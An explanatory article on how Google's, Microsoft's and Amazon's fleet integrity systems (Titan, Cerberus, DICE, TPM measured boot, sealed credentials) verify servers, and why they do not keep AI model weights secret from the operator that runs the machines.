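# Hyperscaler fleet integrity programs and why they do not keep model weights secret from the operator

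## Fleet integrity, model weights and who must be trusted

A hyperscaler is a company that runs data centres on a very large scale and rents out computing from them. The best known are Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Microsoft describes its Azure fleet as millions of servers, with thousands joining every day and thousands of others going through reboots, operating system refreshes or repairs. Nobody can inspect that many machines by hand, and each delivery or repair gives someone a chance to alter a machine, by accident or on purpose. So these companies run fleet integrity programs, which check that every machine is genuine and has booted approved software before it handles customers' work.

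AI developers train models on fleets like these. A model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, may be the most valuable thing their owner has, and the owner may want to keep them secret from everyone, including the operator (the organisation that runs the machines and decides what software they boot). The integrity program does not provide that secrecy. It lets the operator check that the machines are running the software the operator chose, but the operator also decides whether that software lets it read the weights.

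### Why operators built their own security chips

A server runs a lot of software before its operating system starts. *Titan in depth* (Savagaonkar and Porter, 2017) describes the order on Google's machines. A small management computer on the server board, the baseboard management controller (BMC), configures the hardware and releases the processor from reset. The processor loads its boot firmware from a flash chip, the firmware loads a boot loader from disk, and the boot loader loads the operating system. Someone who alters one of the early pieces can control everything that loads after it, and reinstalling the operating system won't remove the alteration.

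That worried Google enough to design a chip of its own, Titan. Savagaonkar and Porter cited the rise in attacks on privileged software and the growing research on rootkits, malware that hides at or below the level of the operating system. They added that designing the chip's logic in-house lowers the odds of a hardware backdoor. Amazon built a set of dedicated controllers called Nitro, and Microsoft built a chip called Cerberus. Microsoft's *Project Cerberus* lists four threats: corrupted firmware, malware that exploits bugs in the operating system or the software beneath it, tampering during manufacture, assembly or transit, and malicious insiders with administrative privileges or hardware access. Microsoft (2025) has since put another in-house chip, which guards cryptographic keys, in every new Azure server.

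The firmware security company Eclypsium showed in 2019 that an attacker could rent a whole cloud server, plant malicious BMC firmware in it, and leave it there for the next customer. The US cybersecurity agency CISA later reported that attackers were exploiting a flaw in BMC firmware from the supplier AMI, which The Stack called a first for the industry. The flaw lets a remote attacker create an administrator account without a password. In August 2026 the company runZero disclosed more than a dozen further BMC flaws across the big server makers. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reports that scans found 86,000 BMCs exposed directly to the internet.

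In October 2026, a flaw rated 9.5 out of 10 became public in EDK II, the open-source code that most server makers use to build their boot firmware. Code exploiting the flaw runs before the machine's boot-time defences can start, according to a report by Dan Goodin of Ars Technica that appears in Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026). Microsoft's hardened version of EDK II had also used the vulnerable component.

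### Checking what a machine booted

Any scheme for checking a machine starts from a root of trust, a small chip or circuit whose correct behaviour everyone assumes because nothing underneath can check it. Titan, for example, runs first from code fixed in the chip at manufacture, and it can hold the rest of the server in reset until it has checked the boot firmware.

The basic unit of checking is a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash of a piece of firmware, software or configuration. The machine records the measurement before that piece runs. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing even one byte of the file changes the string, so the hash of an operating system kernel identifies that exact kernel.

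In a measured boot, each layer measures the next before handing over control. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), which supplies much of the field's vocabulary, gives an example with three layers. Code in read-only memory measures the boot loader, and the boot loader measures the kernel. The boot loader must not be able to change the read-only code's measurement of it, or a corrupted boot loader could pass as an intact one.

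People often confuse measured boot with secure boot. Under secure boot, as Microsoft's *Trusted Launch FAQ* explains, each step checks a cryptographic signature on the next, and the boot stops if a signature doesn't match. Measured boot instead records what ran, good or bad. Suppose a company signs a kernel and researchers then find a hole in it. The signature is still genuine, so secure boot will keep accepting that kernel until someone revokes it. Measured boot records that the machine started the old kernel, and somebody elsewhere can act on the record. *Roots of Trust are difficult* (mjg59, 2023) gives another reason for wanting the record. If any component in a secure boot chain fails to do its check, everything after it is suspect. That includes the operating system, which someone may have replaced, so evidence of the machine's state has to come from the root of trust instead.

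Attestation is signed evidence of a device's identity and measurements. The device sends it to a verifier, which checks it against an attestation policy, the list of identities and measurements the verifier accepts. In Azure the verifier is a service inside each cluster. According to Microsoft's *Measured boot and host attestation*, each server sends the service a log of its boot, and the service compares the log with a policy that requires, among other things, that secure boot is on and debugging is off. A server that fails can't communicate with the rest of the fleet until staff have investigated.

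Birkholz and colleagues describe attested systems as being in a good state "(for some value of 'good')", and the owner of the verifier decides what counts as good. In a fleet integrity program, the operator owns the machines and the verifier, and also writes the policy. This suits the operator's aim of learning about its own machines, but an outside party can conclude from a pass only that the operator is satisfied.

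A trusted execution environment (TEE) works differently from the mechanisms above. It is a hardware-isolated area whose memory the host's system software cannot read. The usual cloud example is a confidential virtual machine. Ordinarily the hypervisor, the software that divides one server among several virtual machines, can read each machine's memory. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts that memory, and Google says even a malicious hypervisor cannot access it.

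### Integrity and confidentiality

Integrity means that nobody has altered something without authorisation, and confidentiality means that nobody has read it without authorisation. A system can have either property without the other, though they are easy to confuse because security writing so often discusses them together.

Data can have integrity without confidentiality, and the reverse is also possible. When a company signs software and posts it on a public website, anyone can download it and check the signature to confirm that it is genuine, but nothing about the software is secret. If an owner encrypts a backup without protecting it against tampering, a vandal who gets hold of the file can corrupt it by flipping some bits, even though he cannot read it.

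Secure boot and measured boot are integrity mechanisms. They can also help with confidentiality, because an outsider often needs to run unapproved code on a server before stealing secrets from it. But if the approved kernel includes a tool that lets administrators copy memory to another machine, an administrator can read whatever is in the server's memory. The server is still running the software its policy requires, so it produces correct measurements and accurate attestation.

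### What weights are, and why nobody can recall a copy

A neural network uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn inputs into outputs. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes of storage.

The research organisation RAND (2024) singled out weights for protection because they combine all the computing power, data and improvements in method that went into making them. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Using a stolen copy is far cheaper. RAND put the cost of the computing power needed to run the model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). The thief also needs the model's architecture, but may be able to work it out from the structure of the weights. The copy does not carry the restrictions and monitoring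 that the owner had placed around the model.

Most other secrets in a data centre can be replaced after a theft. An administrator can change a stolen password, and Google gives its servers new credentials and revokes the old ones as part of ordinary patching. Replacing stolen model weights doesn't help, because the thief has the model itself, and the copy will work as well as the original whatever the owner does. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

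RAND also noted that the size of the weight files helps defenders, since terabytes leaving a network are easier to notice than a few pages of text. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* similarly contrasts ideas about how to train models, which a brief conversation can give away, with weights, which are a single digital artifact that somebody has to carry off. This helps against a thief from outside, but much less if the party copying the weights also runs the network monitors.

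### Four adversaries

Whether weights are safe depends on who is trying to get them. Four adversaries should be considered separately, because defences that work well against one can be useless against another.

1. An outsider has no legitimate access and breaks in over the network, tampers with hardware on its way to the data centre, or takes over an employee's account.
2. A rogue employee has real access, either to the hardware or to the administrative systems, and acts alone.
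3. An employee group has enough members in the right jobs to change the approved software, for instance because one can write a change and the others can sign off on it.
4. The operator acts as an organisation. Its management decides to read the weights, or a court or government orders it to.

The operators' own accounts of what they defend against deal mostly with outsiders and rogue employees. In its description of Titanium, the hardware security architecture that includes Titan, Google lists rogue insiders with physical or logical access and external attackers with logical access. The threats include stealing a drive, freezing a memory module and taking it out of the building to read elsewhere, tapping a network cable, and reinstalling old firmware with known vulnerabilities on a server. Google requires more than one person to approve administrative actions, so that no single account can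 cause these harms.

That is a sensible defence against a rogue employee. It does less against a group of employees, who can together give the several approvals the rule requires. It does nothing to stop the operator as an organisation, because the approvers work for the operator. If a lawful order requires the company to hand over a customer's data, the staff who carry it out are doing their jobs. The Titanium list has no entry for Google itself, although Google presents TEEs as a way to isolate customers' work from its administrative access.

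The operator need not be a cloud company. In October 2023 OpenAI wrote, in a passage that VentureBeat quotes, that it did not distribute the weights of its unreleased models outside OpenAI and its technology partner Microsoft. Under such an arrangement, two organisations hold the weights, and the cloud company is the operator if it runs the machines. An AI lab that runs its own data centre is the operator, and may also be the weights owner, the party whose model is in training and who wants the weights kept secret. Such a lab might still reasonably want a guarantee that its infrastructure department cannot read the weights, or that a future management, or a government with a court order, could not simply instruct the department to do so. Partners in a joint training project might want the same guarantee about whichever of them hosts the machines.

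### What a confidential training cluster would guarantee

A confidential training cluster keeps the weights unreadable to the operator throughout training and lets the weights' owner verify this. It would have to give four guarantees together.

The operator must not be able to read the memory that holds the weights, either on the main processors or on the AI chips that do most of the computation. Data must be encrypted on the links between chips inside a server and between servers, since training spreads a large model over many machines that constantly exchange pieces of it. The operator must not have access to the keys, because it could use them to decrypt the data. The weights owner must also get evidence of all this that it can check for itself, because otherwise it has only the operator's promise.

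Birkholz and colleagues describe two uses of attestation that rely on similar machinery but protect different parties. In the first, a network operator uses attestation to get trustworthy reports on the devices attached to its network and admits only those in good condition. Google's and Microsoft's fleet integrity programs do roughly this with servers. In the second, a manufacturer sells devices that contain a machine learning model and wants to keep the model secret from attackers, potentially including the customer who owns the device. The manufacturer's service releases the model, or the key to decrypt it, only after a protected environment in the device has attested to the service. A confidential training cluster would need this second arrangement, with the party that holds the secret doing the checking and the operator treated, like the customer, as a possible attacker.

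Something like it already works on a small scale. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes an example on a confidential virtual machine in Azure. The model arrives encrypted. The virtual machine obtains evidence about itself from the processor, and an Intel service checks that evidence and returns a signed token. The virtual machine sends the token to a key broker, which compares it with a policy. If everything matches, the broker sends back the decryption key in a form that only that virtual machine can open, a step called key release. However, the example runs a finished model on sample health data, which is much simpler than training a large model across thousands of chips.

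With Google's attestation service for confidential computing, Google is the verifier and maintains the reference values and policies, while chip makers such as AMD, Intel and NVIDIA vouch for the hardware. A weights owner who relies on that service is trusting Google to assess its own machines. Customers can instead use open-source tools to fetch the attestation reports directly, and a weights owner worried about the operator would presumably want to. That owner would still have to trust the chip maker, and trust the hardware to withstand someone with physical access to it. Bartock and colleagues say only that the key stays hidden outside the TEE "under normal operation", on a platform with current patches.

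## How a server gets an identity and records what it booted

A signature on attestation evidence is of little use unless the verifier knows which chip made it and where that chip came from. At the Hot Chips conference in 2018, Scott Johnson of Google asked, "how do we even know it is our equipment?" McLellan (2018), reporting on the talk in *Google's Titan*, didn't think this was pure paranoia, given the stories about the US National Security Agency intercepting shipments of Cisco routers and adding malware.

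Google and Microsoft both start by giving every security chip a key pair. The chip keeps the private key secret and signs with it, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures. The company then needs a trustworthy record of which public keys belong to real chips.

### How a Titan chip gets its identity

New Titan chips get their identities in a secure room at the plant where a contractor packages and tests them. Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* describes a room with a camera in every corner and a door that should open only in an operational emergency. Nobody is inside while the equipment works. The chips enter through an enclosure in one wall, and an automated handler presses each one onto a bed of pins that powers it on.

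Each handler contains another Titan chip, called the Scribe, which starts the new chip and sends it a small program, the provisioning firmware. The new chip checks the program's signature with a public key fixed in its read-only memory, so a tampered handler cannot simply feed it other code. The program then takes random bits from the new chip's own random number generator and permanently burns them into the chip's fuses. These bits, which the Scribe never receives, are the internal secret from which the chip will derive all its later keys.

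The new chip derives a key pair from the secret and puts the public key in a record called a personalization manifest. The Scribe collects the manifest and signs it with its own key, and Google stores the signed manifest in a registry. When a server containing that chip joins the production network, Google's systems look for the chip's public key in the registry. A counterfeit chip might have a valid key pair, but its public key would not be in the registry.

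Anyone who controlled the Scribe's signing key could vouch for counterfeits, so Google covers the Scribe in epoxy with unique markings that show tampering. The Scribe holds the key only in memory that loses its contents without power, so a thief who unplugs it doesn't get the key. Each time the Scribe powers on, it has to fetch the key from a Google service, encrypted so that only that Scribe can decrypt it. Google sets this up at an in-person ceremony that requires a minimum number of authorised people.

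Savagaonkar and Porter explain that Google similarly guards the registry's contents with keys that an internal certificate authority keeps offline. A Titan chip can ask this authority for an identity certificate. A quorum of administrators must then direct the authority to check the request against the registry and issue the certificate.

All this makes it hard for a thief or a single dishonest employee to enrol a false chip. But Google runs the ceremony, the key service and the registry, so an outsider has to trust Google about which keys belong in the registry.

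### Microsoft's certificates and Project Odyssey

Microsoft identifies its Cerberus chips with certificates, which are signed statements that a particular public key belongs to a particular holder. Certificates can form a chain that starts from an authority the verifier already trusts, and each holder signs the next holder's certificate. Microsoft runs the authority for Cerberus, so a verifier with the authority's public key can check any Cerberus chip's certificates.

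But a valid certificate doesn't show that the chip is still on its original board, or that the board belongs in that rack. Microsoft tracks this with a system called Project Odyssey. According to Microsoft, suppliers upload a signed list of their security chips' identities to a provenance database. Factories can check the identities against the database as they assemble the chips into components, the components into server blades and the blades into racks. Staff check the racks again when they arrive at the data centre.

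A server's identity can be checked again just before the server takes on customers' work, and Microsoft expects servers to repeat the process periodically while they are in use. If someone has swapped a blade or a motherboard without permission, the identities no longer match, and Microsoft can mark the server for removal and investigation. Lenovo, one of the suppliers, runs the process in its component factories and in the factories that assemble whole systems.

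Someone who could edit the database could hide a swap by making a rogue chip look legitimate. Microsoft therefore backs the database with Azure confidential ledger, a service that runs in TEEs and allows new entries but no changes to old ones. Microsoft compares the database with the ledger at various points to detect changes, and says this reduces the risk of tampering even by its own highly privileged Azure operators.

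Odyssey tracks only the security chips, however. Somebody who left those in place and altered a part they don't measure would presumably pass.

### Binding a key to the firmware

A secret burned into a chip at the factory identifies the chip but not the firmware it is running. If bad firmware reads the secret, an attacker can impersonate the chip from then on, and giving the chip a new secret may be difficult or impossible.

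The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) is an industry standard that deals with both problems. Microsoft developed it under the name RIoT and uses it as one of the roots of trust in Azure data centres. Microsoft says DICE needs so little hardware that even the smallest microcontrollers can support it.

The exact procedure is in the Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024), from the industry consortium that maintains the standard. When the chip resets, a small engine starts before anything else. Only this engine can read the unique device secret (UDS). It measures the first code that will run after it and mixes the measurement with the secret to produce a new value, the compound device identifier (CDI):

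CDI = HMAC(UDS, H(first code))

H is a hash function. HMAC is a hash that also takes a key, in this case the UDS, and nobody can feasibly work out the key from the result. The engine then locks the UDS in hardware so that nothing can read it until the next reset, wipes any traces of it from memory, and passes the CDI and control of the chip to the code it measured.

If malware replaces the first code, its hash is different, so it receives a different CDI and cannot produce the genuine code's keys. If the genuine code has a bug that leaks the CDI, the manufacturer's fix changes the code's hash, and the chip automatically gets a new CDI that the attacker doesn't have.

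Every legitimate update also changes the chip's key, so other machines no longer recognise the chip and it can't decrypt data it encrypted under the old key. Microsoft solves this by splitting the code into layers. The first layer, DICE Core, is small and ideally never changes. It uses the CDI to derive a key pair called DeviceID. This pair stays the same for the life of the device, and its private key never leaves DICE Core.

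DICE Core then measures the main firmware and derives a second key pair, the Alias key, which depends on that measurement. It signs a certificate for the Alias key with the DeviceID key, and the certificate includes information about the firmware. A verifier can follow the certificates from the manufacturer to the DeviceID key, which identifies the device, and then to the Alias key, which identifies the firmware. The main firmware gets only the Alias key, so if it leaks that key, an update replaces the key and the device keeps its identity.

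Titan works similarly, but Google designed its own scheme for the original chips because they predated the relevant standards. According to Google, the chip uses its device key to endorse every signature it makes, and the endorsement includes Titan's firmware version.

Google's Titan chip also keeps old data readable after a firmware update. Its hardware gives firmware version X the keys for version X and every earlier version, but none for later ones. After an update to version X+1, the chip can still decrypt anything it encrypted before. An attacker who reinstalls version X, perhaps because it has a known vulnerability, can't get the key for X+1.

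A DICE chip's measurement does not include the engine at the bottom, so the CDI normally stays the same when the manufacturer updates the engine. The chip therefore cannot prove that its engine is unchanged, and everyone has to trust the manufacturer's process for making such updates.

It also matters who knows the secret. Under the Trusted Computing Group's definition, the manufacturer or the owner may know the UDS, depending on how it got into the chip. Anyone with the UDS and a copy of the firmware could calculate the CDI on an ordinary computer and sign as the chip. Titan chips generate their own secrets, which should rule this out if the provisioning room works as Google describes, but an outsider has no obvious way to confirm that it does.

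OpenTitan, an open-source project to which Google has contributed what it learned from Titan, distinguishes the chip's maker from its owner. OpenTitan's *Device Attestation* describes two identity keys, one that the maker endorses at manufacture and one for the owner's identity. This lets the chip's buyer, which in a cloud is the operator, have attestation checked against a certificate authority of its own choice.

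### Power-on and the first instruction

Titan sits on the wires between a processor and the flash chip that holds its boot firmware. The processor may be the server's main one, a BMC or an AI accelerator. When the power comes on, Google Cloud gives the order of events as follows:

1. Titan holds the processor in reset, so that it can't run anything, and starts its own code from read-only memory.
2. Titan tests its memory, including the read-only part, for signs of tampering.
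3. It checks the signature on its own firmware, mixes that firmware's identity into the keys it derives, and loads the firmware.
4. The Titan firmware checks the signature on the boot firmware in the flash chip. Until this check succeeds, the processor cannot read the flash.
5. Titan releases the processor, which begins to run the boot firmware.
6. The boot firmware finishes configuring the machine and may start further programs. The processor can measure these and send the measurements to Titan.

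Google calls the result first-instruction integrity, meaning that Google can identify the boot firmware and operating system a machine started, from the first instruction the processor ran.

It isn't obvious which instruction is the first, though. *A Vendor-Agnostic Root of Trust for Measurement* (McCune and Altherr, 2017) defines it as the first data the machine loads from rewritable storage. That may be the boot firmware, code for the separate management controller in Intel's chipsets, or a microcode patch, which changes how the processor carries out instructions. Google may not fully understand what some of these flash regions contain. Titan can still check them, because it reads the whole flash chip and only has to compare the bytes with the expected ones.

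Titan sits between the processor and its boot firmware, so the processor can't boot without it, and Titan can put the whole board back into reset at any time. The more common security chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), usually sits outside that path and acts only when software sends it a command. McCune and Altherr point out that software doesn't have to use such a chip until it needs one of the chip's keys.

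Intel's Boot Guard also checks the earliest firmware. It works only with Intel processors and chipsets, and it doesn't cover the firmware of a BMC or a NIC (network interface card). McCune and Altherr found that it can run alongside Titan, in which case a dishonest employee at Google or Intel could defeat only one of the two checks.

This design reduced speed and required more engineering effort. The connection to the flash chip wasn't designed for a device in the middle, so Google had to run it more slowly to give Titan time to decide. This makes the first read of the firmware take longer. To avoid a slow update during a reboot, Google keeps two copies of the firmware and prepares the spare in advance, which takes roughly twice the space. On plug-in cards, the slower start left little time to spare before the card had to respond to the server. Google was unsure enough about the design that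 it first designed its boards to also work without Titan in the path.

Titan also checks signatures during updates, so that only authentic images reach the flash chip. Google signs Titan's own firmware with a key it keeps offline under the control of several people. Google's newer designs build the root of trust into the processor's chip, because an attacker with physical access can tamper with the wires between separate chips.

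### Cerberus and NIST's three duties

Cerberus also sits between the host and the flash chip that stores the host's firmware. Microsoft says Cerberus intercepts the host's accesses to the flash so that it can measure them continuously, before boot and while the machine is running. It covers the motherboard's boot firmware, the BMC and the firmware on peripheral devices.

Cerberus checks firmware against a Platform Firmware Manifest, a list of the versions that Microsoft has authorised, and provides a measurement of the platform to the cluster's verifier, the Host Attestation Service. Unlike a signature check, the manifest can exclude an old version with a known vulnerability. Google deals with old versions through the policy on each machine's sealed credentials.

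Microsoft still uses Cerberus in its hardware. According to Microsoft's *azihsm-fw*, the firmware for the chip that protects keys in new Azure servers builds on the Cerberus code.

Microsoft describes Cerberus as compliant with NIST's SP 800-193 guidelines. The final version, *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018), recommends mechanisms that protect a machine's firmware, detect unauthorised changes and recover from attacks. The guidelines cover much more than the main boot firmware, because a computer may have tens or hundreds of small controllers, each with its own firmware, and many of them are highly privileged. The public draft (Regenscheid, 2017) warned that an attack on this firmware could disable a machine, perhaps permanently, or plant lasting malware that sends data out.

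The draft defined the three duties fairly precisely:

- Protection keeps firmware and critical data from corruption, for example by making sure that updates are authentic.
- Detection finds out when firmware or critical data has become corrupt.
- Recovery restores them to a state of integrity, either after the machine detects corruption or when someone with authority orders it.

Microsoft's Cerberus design implements the duties of protection, detection and recovery in hardware. The flash chip has separate areas for the active firmware, a recovery copy and an incoming update. Cerberus protects the firmware by verifying an update in the incoming area, and it detects bad firmware by verifying the active copy at boot. If the active copy is bad, Cerberus can verify the recovery copy and use it instead. The design also requires every active component in the server to identify both its hardware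 and its firmware through DICE.

A machine may perform only some of these duties. According to AMI, which supplies firmware to server makers, NIST calls a platform "protected" if all its critical devices meet the protection guidelines, even if they can't fully repair themselves. A platform is "recoverable" if all its critical devices can detect corruption and recover from it, and "resilient" only if it meets all the guidelines.

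Once the boot firmware is running, secure boot checks the software that comes next. On Azure servers, it uses one list of the signers and hashes of trusted software and another of the hashes of software that is no longer trusted. According to Microsoft, a program on both lists is treated as untrusted. Enrolment keys control changes to the lists, and a single platform key controls changes to the enrolment keys. The platform key can also turn secure boot off. It represents the platform's owner, which in Azure is Microsoft.

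### How a register records the boot

Azure records each server's boot in its TPM. The TPM contains a set of platform configuration registers, each large enough to hold one hash. Software can't write a value of its choice into a register. As Osborn and Challener (2013) describe, it sends the TPM a register number and a hash, and the TPM works out the new value for itself. This operation is called extending the register, and the rule is:

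new value = H(old value || measurement)

The two bars mean that the TPM joins the old value and the measurement end to end before hashing them. Take a register that starts at V₀, usually all zeros, and a machine that boots in three stages. The measurements of the firmware, the boot loader and the kernel are f, b and k. The register then goes through these values:

V₁ = H(V₀ || f)

V₂ = H(V₁ || b)

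V₃ = H(V₂ || k)

Each value feeds into the next, so V₃ depends on all three measurements and on their order.

In a simplified example, every measurement is a two-digit number, and H joins two such numbers into one four-digit number and takes the remainder after dividing by 97. The register starts at 00. Joining it with the firmware's measurement, 41, gives 0041, which leaves a remainder of 41. Joining that with the boot loader's measurement, 17, gives 4117, which leaves 43. Joining that with the kernel's measurement, 68, gives 4368, which leaves 03.

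| Boot | Measurements in order | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 41, 17, 68 | 41 | 43 | 03 |
| Boot loader altered | 41, 18, 68 | 41 | 44 | 06 |
| Boot loader and kernel swapped | 41, 68, 17 | 41 | 94 | 08 |

The altered boot loader changes one measurement by one, which makes the final value wrong even though the genuine kernel loaded afterwards. In the last row, the machine measured the same components as in the approved boot but in a different order, which also changes the final value.

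The toy hash is far too weak to use. An altered boot loader could send 65 as the kernel's measurement instead of 68. The last step would then be 4465, which leaves 03, so the register would hold the expected value. A real hash function such as SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, and nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a chosen one, so malware that has already changed the register can't restore the expected value.

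A register's value can stand for a single sequence of measurements as long as nobody can find two sequences that end in the same value. Osborn and Challener rely on the stronger assumption that the hash function is one-to-one, which is not strictly true of any hash function because there are far more possible inputs than outputs.

Malware might instead try to clear the register and record clean measurements. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) allows a register to be changed only by extending or resetting it. It also specifies that nobody should be able to reset the TPM without also resetting the component that starts the measuring, usually the main processor. To get a fresh record, the attacker would have to reboot the machine, which would itself be recorded.

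A verifier that receives a final value of 06 instead of 03 can't determine from that value what went wrong, so the machine also keeps a log of each measurement. The verifier repeats the calculation from the log and compares the result with the register value that the TPM has signed, which won't match if somebody has edited the log. If the values match, the verifier can assess the entries one by one. Machines normally use several registers, for instance one for the boot firmware, one for add-in cards and one for the operating system loader, which makes it easier to find the stage that changed.

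The log can cover settings as well as programs. Microsoft measures the lists that secure boot uses, so a change to a server's list of trusted software will appear in the log.

The TPM can't verify that the measurements it receives are true, so the first measurement has to come from a component that the measured program can't influence, such as Titan. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* recommends that a dedicated component measure the first rewritable code on each processor.

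### What a measurement cannot show

A measurement identifies a program but doesn't show whether the program is safe. Google gives the example of a kernel, version A, in which researchers discover a vulnerability. The discovery doesn't change the kernel's hash, so an attacker who already knew about the vulnerability could have exploited it on machines that passed every check. Google responds by releasing a fixed version B and changing what its machines must boot, but it can do that only after it learns of the problem. Similarly, servers whose firmware had the EDK II flaw of October 2026 would have produced exactly the measurements their operators expected.

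A measurement also describes a program as it was just before it started. If an attacker breaks into a running kernel and changes its code in memory, the file on disk is still the approved one and the TPM's registers don't change. A new attestation won't reveal the change, because a server that booted a month ago will present month-old measurements with a fresh signature. Cerberus keeps working after boot, but it monitors the flash chip that holds the firmware, and the altered kernel is in main memory.

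Microsoft tries to cover some of this period with a code integrity policy, which defines which drivers and other programs may run with the kernel's privileges. A violation alerts the security team. This should catch an attacker who loads an unapproved driver. It protects less against an attacker who exploits a bug in an approved driver that is already running, who doesn't need to load a new program.

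Titan can at least help investigators after an attack. Savagaonkar and Porter describe how it signs entries in a machine's audit log together with the value of a counter that can only go up. If somebody later deletes or edits an entry, investigators can detect the gap or mismatch, even if that person had full administrative control of the machine. But Titan signs only the entries it receives, and an attacker who controls the kernel may be able to stop new ones from reaching it.

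## How the fleet admits a machine or shuts it out

Google and Microsoft use the record of what a server booted to decide whether it gets working credentials. In Google's fleet, a machine credential consists of a server's own key pair and a certificate for it from Google's internal certificate authority. Before two servers exchange traffic on the production network, each checks that the authority has certified the other's public key (Google, 2024). Other servers won't exchange traffic with a server that lacks a usable credential, even if it has power and a network cable.

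### How Google seals a credential

Google seals a server's credential, which means encrypting it so that only that server's Titan chip can decrypt it, and only after the server has booted approved software. The policy attached to the credential might, for example, specify a particular release of the operating system kernel.

The sealing happens as part of a software update, in this order:

1. Google's machine automation system starts the update and tells the credential service which software versions it intends the server to run.
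2. The credential service asks the server's Titan chip for a sealing key. The key comes with a policy, so that Titan will use it only if the server has booted the intended software.
3. The credential service compares the key's policy with the versions that the automation system announced. If they match, the service issues a new machine credential.
4. The service encrypts the credential with the sealing key.
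5. The encrypted credential goes onto the server's disk, ready for Titan to decrypt at later boots.

The comparison in step 3 is needed because the server may already be compromised when the service contacts it. Malware on the server might return a sealing key with a looser policy, such as one that allows any kernel. Titan signs what it sends, so the service can confirm that the key and its policy came from a genuine chip, then reject the policy if it doesn't match the plan.

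At the next boot, the operating system gets the credential only if all the measurements match the policy. If they don't, the server can't decrypt the file that holds the credential, and it receives no work until Google's automated repair system has dealt with the machine. Someone who steals the disk can't decrypt the file either, because every Titan chip has different sealing keys.

A thief might instead tap the wires between the processor and Titan to capture the credential after Titan decrypts it. Google is developing a defence based on industry standards and on Caliptra, a design for a root of trust inside the processor's chip.

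None of this keeps the credential secret from Google. The credential service issues the credential before encrypting it, so the service appears to handle it in readable form. This is fine for Google, which wants to stop the wrong servers from using its credentials and has no reason to hide them from itself. But a weights owner who wanted to keep a decryption key secret from the operator couldn't let the operator's service seal it.

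### Why using the credential counts as attestation

The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Attestation Framework Part 1* (2025) calls it explicit attestation when a device sends evidence to a verifier. In implicit attestation, the device has a capability, typically the use of a secret key, that works only if the device is the right one and in an acceptable state. Anyone who sees the device use the key can conclude that its state is acceptable.

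Google's sealed credentials are a form of implicit attestation. When a server requests a file from a storage server, the storage server checks the requesting server's certificate and has that server prove that it holds the matching private key. The requesting server can hold that key only if its Titan chip decrypted it, which happens only after an approved boot. The storage server therefore needs neither a boot log nor a list of approved kernels to establish that the requesting server booted its intended software. The check adds almost no work, because the two servers have to authenticate each other anyway.

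This reasoning depends on knowing how the credential was created. The Trusted Computing Group requires someone to vouch for any implicit attestation capability, because a verifier can't learn anything about the firmware from seeing a key used unless it knows that the key depends on the firmware. Google's own servers can assume that the credential service sealed every credential properly. An outsider would have to trust Google on this and also ask Google which software the policy allowed.

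An attacker who breaks into the running kernel can presumably use the decrypted credential too, at least until Google revokes it.

Machine credentials also control which servers can run Google's services. Most of these services run on Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines, and each service has its own credential, according to Google's account of its BeyondProd security architecture (2024). Borg's central controller sends a service's credential to a server over a channel secured with the server's machine credential, so a server that can't decrypt its machine credential can't receive the credentials its jobs need. In 2017, the controller replaced job credentials about every two days, according to Google's *Application Layer Transport Security* (2017).

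In addition to implicit attestation, Google can challenge a machine's security chips directly just before scheduling work on it, and compare the signed responses with a policy for that machine.

### Replacing kernel A with kernel B

Google can use sealing to enforce an update, as in its example of replacing the vulnerable kernel A with the fixed kernel B. When Google rolls out kernel B, it also issues every machine a new credential, sealed to a policy that only kernel B satisfies, and revokes the old credentials.

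A machine may miss the update, or an attacker may put kernel A back on it. In either case, the machine has the new credential on its disk, but Titan won't decrypt it because the boot measurements don't match the policy. The machine may also still have the old credential, which Titan would presumably decrypt because the machine booted kernel A, as the old policy requires. But Google has revoked the old credential, so other machines won't accept it.

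| Kernel the machine boots | Old credential, sealed to A | New credential, sealed to B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Opens, but Google has revoked it | Does not open | Shut out until it runs kernel B |
| B | Does not open, and Google has revoked it | Opens | Admitted |

Google has to both issue new credentials and revoke the old ones. Without the revocation, machines on kernel A could keep using their old credentials, and revoking them without issuing new ones would shut out the whole fleet, including the machines Google had already fixed.

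Revocation therefore has to work quickly and at very large scale. In 2017, many of the certificates on Google's production machines had no expiry date, because expiry dates can cause outages when machines' clocks disagree. Google instead listed the identifiers of revoked certificates in a single file and sent it to its machines. Compression reduced the list from several hundred megabytes to a few. Each machine checked its local copy whenever it set up a new secure connection, so a machine with a revoked certificate would lose access as the new list reached the machines it connected to.

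The same procedure works for a vulnerability in the boot firmware, which Titan measures before it runs. Any machine that hasn't booted the fixed version loses access automatically, even if Google has lost track of it, so staff don't have to find and disconnect each vulnerable machine by hand.

### Versioned keys

A vulnerability in Titan's own firmware is harder to deal with, because Titan enforces the policies. An attacker who controlled the firmware might be able to make Titan decrypt the credential even when the policy forbids it. Google can't fix this with a stricter policy, because the same firmware would have to enforce it.

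It relies instead on Titan's versioned keys, which come from the chip's hardware. Titan firmware carries a signed version number, and Google raises the number when it fixes a vulnerability. When the chip starts, its boot loader checks the signature, reads the number and passes it to the hardware, which then gives the firmware these keys:

| Titan firmware running | Key for version 1 | Key for version 2 | Key for version 3 |
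|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Version 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Version 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A chain of hashes is one simple way to get this pattern, whether or not Titan uses it. The hardware would derive the key for the highest version, K₃, from the chip's secret, and then calculate the others:

K₂ = H(K₃)

K₁ = H(K₂)

Firmware with version 2 would receive K₂. It could hash K₂ to get K₁, but it couldn't feasibly work backwards from K₂ to K₃.

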